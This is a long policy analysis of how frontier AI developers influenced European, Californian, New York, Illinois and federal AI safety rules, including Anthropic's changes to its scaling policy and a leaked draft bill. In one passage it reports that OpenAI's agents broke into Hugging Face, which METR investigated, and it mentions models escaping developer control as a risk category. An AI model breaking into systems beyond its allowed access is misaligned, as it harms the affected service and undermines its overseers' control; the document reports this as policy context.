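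Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The code is voluntary, so the fines are for breaking the act, but the Commission will judge signatories largely by whether they follow the code.

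### The American state laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer doesn't have to meet any particular standard in these areas. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

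Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, could write in its framework that its chief executive will weigh each model's risks against its benefits before release. If a model then scored badly on a test for biological weapons, and the chief executive weighed the risks and decided to release it, Larkfield would probably have complied with SB 53, but under Anthropic's 2023 policy it would have had to stop.

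The table compares that policy with the European code and the Californian law.

| Subject | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Anthropic defines them and tests for them | Each developer defines its own tiers of risk | Each developer describes how it sets them |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Continue only if the developer judges the risk acceptable | No duty to stop |
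| Serious incidents | Share them with other developers, for more dangerous models | Report to authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Changes to the framework | The board approves them | The developer informs the AI Office | The developer publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days |
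| Largest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million |

California dropped the pause but added several duties that no company could impose on itself. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal models. The law also protects employees who work on safety incidents from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the attorney general.

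Legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy opponents. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and dropped a requirement that developers publish their assessments of internal models. The framework duties in the final bill were close to what the large companies already did. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

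It is hard to credit the companies with raising the standard. METR expected governments to start from the voluntary frameworks and ask for more. California's legislators did, but then gave up much of what they had asked for. Existing practice may have made a modest law easier to pass, since nobody could call it impossible to follow. It may also have helped opponents argue that the law should go no further. Only the early drafts and the reasons for each cut could show which effect was larger.

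New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the closest any of the three states came to requiring a pause. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

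Illinois's SB 315 includes outside audits, an idea California had dropped. These too resemble something a company had promised. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will hire a third party about once a year to review whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer won't judge whether the models are safe, and neither will an auditor who checks Larkfield against its own vague framework.

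Legal enforcement can make frameworks vaguer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of updates that, in its first year under the policy, it finished a round of tests three days late. Nobody could fine it for the delay. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse. Under SB 53, a developer that wrote an exact deadline into its legal framework and missed it could face a penalty, but a promise to test "regularly" would carry little risk. The penalty is small, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a lawyer would still advise the company not to commit to an exact deadline.

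### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. In the previous version, from May 2025, Anthropic had still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the new version, it set out measures the whole industry should take to keep the risk low, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

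Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only while it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have shown that they can contain catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so.

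Anthropic added other duties in exchange. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its argument depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress.

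Anthropic explained the change partly by admitting that its plan for influencing governments had not worked as it hoped. It had expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also wrote that federal action had been slow. This experience weakens the idea that a developer can use its own models to warn officials, because even the best evidence available may be too weak to convince anyone.

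Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought the old promise gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

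Mowshowitz was less forgiving, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This could be true even if the new policy is more honest. Someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary can't go back and decide again.

METR had anticipated the problem in 2023. It suggested that a developer might keep going if its rivals' models posed an unacceptable danger, but only after trying everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities plainly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new reports could do this if they are candid enough. Williams and Freund thought that in early 2026 the company was campaigning for regulation less than its own reasoning required. That June, Anthropic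 called for the government to have the power to block releases, which partly answered their criticism.

### Whether the law had locked anything in

In December 2025, Anthropic said SB 53 would ensure that companies' commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, 2025). Two months later, Anthropic abandoned its best-known safety commitment, and SB 53 did not prevent this.

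California had never required anyone to pause, and it could hold Anthropic to a pause only if the company had put one in the framework it filed under SB 53. But Anthropic had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other laws, and said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. The compliance framework is the weaker document that Calvin complained about.

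Even a pause written into the compliance framework would not have been permanent. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic would have had little trouble meeting that requirement, since it changed its voluntary policy in public and explained the change at length. The law protects the public from secret changes but does much less to protect them from bad changes that are disclosed.

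More of the old promise survives in Europe. Under the code, which Anthropic signed, the company must still judge a model's risks acceptable before going ahead. It can set lenient criteria, but the Commission can now question them and order changes if they fall short of the act. The strongest of the texts that grew out of the frameworks is therefore one that independent experts drafted and the companies only commented on.

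A seat at the table helps explain how frameworks became law, but not all of their contents did. California now requires every developer above its thresholds to have a framework and follow it, and prohibits lying about it, which is a real gain over 2023. The part that might have stopped a dangerous model didn't become law in the United States, and the company that introduced it no longer promises it.

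### Embedded evaluators

The use of embedded evaluators has moved toward law much faster than frameworks, which took two years to get from Anthropic's first policy to a signed law. Embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and later that month the White House Accord called for similar steps across the industry. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei, who now wants the law to require them. His proposal came about two months after Anthropic's commitment, and no legislature has yet adopted it.

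They would address a weakness in every framework described above: the developer supplies most of the information. Williams and Freund say that under version 3.0 Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework". The policy guarantees an outside review of a Risk Report only when a model could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers see a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment. Someone who works inside the company could compare the report with the test results behind it, or notice that staff were using a worrying model before anyone outside knew it existed.

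Altman's promise, which came within days, is what the race to the top predicts, but OpenAI had other reasons to make it. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and METR had published an investigation of the attack in August, so OpenAI was already under pressure to let outsiders in. METR had also assessed four developers early in the year, before Amodei's commitment. Anthropic may have turned an already growing demand into a specific promise, which is a useful contribution, though a smaller one than creating the demand.

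Agreeing to have evaluators also leaves open who chooses and pays them, what they may publish, and whether they can delay a release. Anthropic has answered some of these questions for the people who review its Risk Reports. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers. A law on embedded evaluators could impose rules like these on every developer. If legislators followed SB 53 instead and only made developers describe their arrangements, Larkfield could comply even if it had just one evaluator with no authority.

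## Developers and state AI safety bills

State bills are the best place to look for cases in which a developer changed a law, because the record is public. A company writes to a committee, legislators publish a new draft, and anyone can compare the letter with the draft.

### SB 1047 before the amendments

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047 in 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, none of which builds AI models. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes the bill as it stood in June. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. A developer would have had to:

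- be able to shut a model down completely, and write a safety plan, before training it;
- test the model before release, and not release it if there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm;
- pass an outside audit, starting in 2028;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen all this. The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of what the model cost to develop, or 30% for later violations.

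The committee called these duties "not onerous", because developers already claimed to do much the same. It opened its analysis with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". OpenAI itself later opposed the bill.

### Anthropic's "Support if Amended" letter

The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 when Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The company promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

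Anthropic's main proposed change concerned when the state could act. Each developer would write and publish its own safety plan. The state could punish a developer for having no plan, failing to follow its plan, lying about it or creating an imminent catastrophic risk, but not for writing a weak plan. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, an approach Anthropic called deterrence.

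Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to take reasonable precautions and should share liability if they didn't, because a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse harmful requests. It contrasted this with a laptop's manufacturer, which courts don't blame when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, since the manufacturer can't prevent it.

Deterrence is limited because a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its shareholders bear at most a tenth of the cost, so they have too little reason to be careful. Liability also comes too late for anyone the catastrophe kills. Anthropic conceded in its letter that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage these risks, which supports letting the state act early.

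In the letter, Anthropic also asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, extend the deadline for reporting incidents to 15 days, and remove contractors from the whistleblower protections. It wanted to drop a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. If a court ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, Anthropic wanted the company to be allowed to keep a few highly secure copies.

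### What legislators changed in August

Wiener's amendments, published on 15 August, removed the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed the state's power to sue before anyone was hurt. The final bill allowed fines only when a model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’*, Wiener said he had "accepted a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic. He said the changes also addressed concerns from "many others in the industry", so Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for them. Still, this is the clearest case of influence in any of the fights over state bills, because Anthropic made a written request, the text changed three weeks later in the direction it wanted, and the bill's author acknowledged the connection.

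Some amendments made the bill stricter. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published by the bill's supporters, explains that state guidance for auditors had previously not been mandatory. The amended bill allowed the state to set binding requirements for auditors and the attorney general to seek penalties against any who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, the cloud rule and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

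In a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Amodei described the new bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic wanted. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". He still worried that the attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer before any harm had occurred, and he criticized the bill's proponents for being slow to remove unnecessary burdens. The letter helped the bill, but Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it.

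On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Amodei agreed that Congress might be better placed to set such rules, but he doubted that it would act in time. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, so Newsom had a letter of qualified support from one leading developer and clear opposition from three others.

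### Whether the amendments helped

One reading is that Anthropic made it possible for SB 1047 to pass. Christian Grose, a professor of political science and public policy at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. The other is that Anthropic helped weaken the bill and gained nothing, because Newsom vetoed it in September anyway.

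The votes don't show whether the amendments decided the outcome. The amended bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and won its final Senate vote 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate had passed the stricter version by a wider margin, but opponents spent the summer organizing, and that version might have done worse than the amended one in August. A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly, so the amendments decided the outcome there only if they won over at least nine members. They may also have helped the bill get out of the Appropriations Committee, which could have stopped it without a vote of the full Assembly.

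The amendments didn't satisfy the bill's opponents in Congress. On the day they came out, eight California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill. One of them was Ro Khanna, who two years later complained that Amodei's proposals for regulating AI didn't go far enough. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024).

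Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with what Anthropic had negotiated. In his veto message, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Amodei had considered the focus on large developers a strength of the bill. Newsom also thought the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which seems closer to the original bill than to Anthropic's proposal.

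Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. A year later he signed a bill that also applied only to very large models, so model size can't have been his whole objection to SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says that he "buckled under industry pressure". If so, the developers who simply opposed the bill got what they wanted, and the improvements another developer had negotiated never took effect.

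### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Transformer found it ironic that these recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but noted that the report contained little about legal liability.

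Wiener built SB 53 around the report. The result looks a lot like Anthropic's letter of July 2024 without the liability:

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | The company decides | The plan must include reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | The company decides |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
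| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Remove | Kept, with lighter duties for contractors | Removed |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | No new liability |

This resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic effectively wrote SB 53, because Wiener had just lost a stricter bill, other companies disliked the same provisions, and the experts had recommended transparency. But on some points the legislature moved away from the experts' advice and toward the industry's position. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the expert panel wanted whistleblower protections to cover contractors and third parties as well as employees. The panel had also emphasized independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits.

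They made these cuts in late August and early September 2025. Besides reducing the penalties, they raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If someone stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading.

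The committee says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but does not say who raised each concern. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. They still considered a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, so they are unlikely to have accepted the earlier maximum of $10 million.

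OpenAI had also asked for changes. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a limited version of this, under which the state's Office of Emergency Services may instead accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict as SB 53. Politico attributed the September amendments to "apparent input from OpenAI, others" in a headline visible in a link from KQED.

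OpenAI remained critical of the bill and did not endorse it, though it may have shaped the federal clause. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reports that the company warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 California environmental law that critics blame for long and costly lawsuits over new construction. Meta had set up a California super PAC that Transformer described as meant to discourage AI regulation.

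### Testing Amodei's claim about SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments and in the final week of the legislative session. An endorsement that late could hardly have changed the text. It could have helped the bill pass, but the Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

If Anthropic's endorsement mattered, it mattered most for Newsom's decision to sign the bill. KQED thought it might help persuade him. But before Anthropic endorsed the bill, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, had told Transformer that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign it by the end of September. On that estimate, the endorsement could have raised the probability by at most 25 percentage points. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet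 Tech Industry Tastes*, suggests another reason he found it easier to accept than SB 1047.

Wiener told KQED that it can be difficult to tell what position many AI companies will take on safety, but "Never Anthropic". This was surprising praise, because a year earlier Anthropic had told legislators that it might or might not support his bill at the time. Wiener was also trying to get SB 53 signed, so he had good reason to praise the bill's only major supporter in the industry.

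In the October 2026 reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and was not the limiting factor. Some of the record supports him. He told KQED at the time that the bill could go further. His August 2024 letter had suggested outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, so Anthropic probably did not want the audits removed. Trade groups also opposed the bill, which makes it easy to believe that someone else was the obstacle.

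Other parts of the record fit less well. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, as Anthropic had asked them to do with SB 1047, so Anthropic would have had to change its position to argue for a stronger SB 53 on that point. In the excerpt from its support letter that the committee printed, Anthropic requests no additions. It praises the bill for following the experts' principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure, although legislators had just removed the audits that would have provided verification.

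Anthropic had also lowered its own standard for an acceptable law. In August 2024 Amodei called incentives to make safety plans effective an essential part of regulation, and warned that without them a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. SB 53 lets companies write weak plans, provided they follow them, and doesn't create the liability he had wanted. Supporting it may have been sensible when nothing stronger could pass, but this made Anthropic's endorsement weaker evidence to legislators of what was safe than of what could pass.

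A request from Anthropic to keep the audits or the higher fines, dated before legislators cut them, would be strong evidence for Amodei's claim. Without one, the claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if it is true, being overruled on how strong a bill should be is evidence that a company had access and good intentions, but doesn't show that it had influence.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, banned dangerous releases, protected contractors who reported problems, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for later violations to $3 million. They also replaced the bill's threshold, which was based on spending on computing power, with annual revenue of $500 million, as in California.

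The lower fines and the revenue threshold address Jack Clark's complaint about the danger to smaller companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei cites the threshold as sparing small firms, although startups dispute that it frees them from the costs. This evidence doesn't show that Clark influenced the changes, because Hochul was bringing the bill into line with an existing California law and could have done so without hearing from him.

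Each concession that weakened SB 53 in California also made it easier for New York to accept a weaker law, so whoever won those concessions may have influenced both laws.

### Illinois and California in 2026

Illinois, by contrast, added outside audits in SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill, but Transformer reports that Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it.

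In under two years, OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 in 2024, to asking for a way around SB 53 in 2025, to endorsing a bill in 2026 with the kind of audit California had dropped. Amodei's "race to the top" argument would predict this change, since Anthropic had shown that a developer could support regulation and keep growing. But OpenAI already had to follow SB 53 by then, and an audit of its own safety policy was a modest addition. The change in OpenAI's position doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

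OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills on independent checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. A company's support for a bill that already suits it is weaker evidence of influence than Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, because the company can support the bill without any change to the text.

Advocacy groups supported these bills more consistently than any developer did. Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Secure AI Project backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. These groups helped put the bills before legislators without building any models. Developers had more effect on how strict the bills were, and where their effect is traceable, they mostly made the bills less strict.

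The table lists the evidence for each developer's effect as strong where the bill's author confirmed the link, moderate where a change to the bill matches a dated request from the developer, and weak where the change has another obvious explanation or nobody has identified a change.

| Bill | Developer and position | Date taken | Change traceable to it | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
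| SB 1047 | Anthropic: support if amended, then benefits "likely outweigh" costs | 23 July and 21 August 2024 | State office abolished and early enforcement narrowed | Vetoed | Strong on the text, weak on the outcome |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI: opposed | 21 August 2024 | None in the text; may have contributed to the veto | Vetoed | Weak |
| SB 1047 | Google and Meta: opposed | Summer 2024 | None in the text; may have contributed to the veto | Vetoed | Weak |
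| SB 53 | OpenAI: asked California to accept European or federal compliance instead | 11 August 2025 | State may accept federal rules that are at least as strict | Signed | Moderate |
| SB 53 | Anthropic: endorsed | 8 September 2025 | None in the text; may have helped win the signature | Signed | Weak |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic: Clark warned about the fines | 2025 | Lower fines, though these also follow California | Signed after amendments | Weak |
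| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic: endorsed | By May 2026 | None identified | Passed the House unanimously; governor promised to sign | Weak |

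## Developers and federal AI legislation

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so any influence developers have had there can be seen only in the bills that members proposed, defeated or rewrote. Almost all of the disputes over those bills have involved preemption of state law.

### Why preemption is the central dispute

Congress can write a federal law as a ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, or as a floor, which lets them. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. If Congress set a 15-day deadline, New York could keep its shorter one only if the federal deadline were a floor.

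The technology industry mostly wants federal law to limit how strictly states can regulate AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at a Washington conference on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would cost small businesses the most. CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

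Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied to Schruers that states can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed even a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Preemption is also the main thing supporters of regulation can offer in a trade. A senator who wants mandatory audits may get them by agreeing to override state laws that companies dislike. A safety-motivated developer would also benefit from a single set of rules, so when it proposes such a trade, legislators can't easily tell whether it cares more about the audits or the preemption.

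### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The provision included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

Some prominent technology leaders welcomed the idea of a moratorium when Senator Ted Cruz raised it at a hearing in May, WPLN reports, and industry groups backed it. OpenAI had already argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, though the moratorium wouldn't have set any. Amodei opposed the moratorium, writing in the *New York Times* that June that ten years was "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead, requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and reduce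 risks before releasing them, as Mint's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a 10-year AI regulation freeze* explains.

Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill without Democratic votes but restricted it to taxing and spending. To make the moratorium fit, Cruz tied it to federal grants for broadband and AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how this backfired when advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI.

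Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most vocal Republican opponent, then agreed to a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Advocacy groups said a loophole in the compromise would still remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Blackburn withdrew her support and joined Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

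Opposition to the moratorium was less solid the day before the vote than the result suggests. When Blackburn withdrew her support, a reporter counted only three likely Republican opponents, and Cruz still thought he could win. Her reversal probably decided the outcome, and most other senators joined her once the moratorium was going to lose.

She had a lot of support outside the Senate. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium. Parents whose children had died because of online harms asked senators to remove it. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged listeners of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators. According to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, he also says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks and others. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse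 signals for tech policy* (2025) notes that Trump never took a specific position.

The moratorium vote, the most important federal vote on AI so far, went the way Anthropic wanted, but for reasons that had little to do with the company. Amodei's article may have helped senators answer the claim that American AI companies needed the moratorium, but it could hardly have mattered much compared with opposition from 17 governors from the president's own party. Mowshowitz, who wanted the moratorium to fail, wrote in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* that the opposition that defeated it had essentially nothing to do with the catastrophic risks he worries about most.

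### The proposals of 2026

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November 2025. The next round of proposals offered something in exchange for preemption. Dean Ball wrote an early version, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, before he joined OpenAI. He suggested that Congress stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years and make large developers disclose how they handle safety.

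In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 270-page draft that would also have preempted certain state laws for three years. They may have taken the period from Ball, though three years is an obvious choice. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Blackburn was negotiating a different trade, in which Congress would preempt some state AI laws and pass bills on children's online safety and deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

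On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate the people who deploy or use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

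Other members had their own bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Senator Mark Warner proposed a framework for testing models before deployment, and that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

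Anthropic published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had previously asked for little more than transparency laws, export controls and data on jobs because these measures "felt like" all that was possible when most policymakers and companies wanted the government to leave AI alone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he now wants mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

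The framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, that preemption of state laws "should be surgical" and leave states free to regulate whatever the federal law didn't cover.

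On 9 September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Its proposals were less detailed and had fewer explicit limits than those Amodei made in November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing congressional offices a draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess each company and its models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

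The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic took the numbers from California's SB 53, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

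Even then, Commerce could not shut the model down itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia for an order. That order could cover a model the company was using only internally. The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft would also override state rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act.

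Suppose an evaluator at Larkfield, the imaginary developer, finds that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. She would have 72 hours after finishing her assessment to tell Commerce, which could then go to court. But Larkfield's lawyers could argue that no danger is imminent, since nobody outside the company can use the model. The judge might have to wait to act until shortly before the release, or until someone stole the model's weights.

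### The criticism and Cimino's reply

Some experts defended parts of the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and said other frontier developers had not done as much. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act because it would keep auditors employed continuously and give them better access to information. But the draft gave the government almost no power to write further rules and a much weaker power to shut models down. It also didn't require the government to license auditors, and Bullock expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

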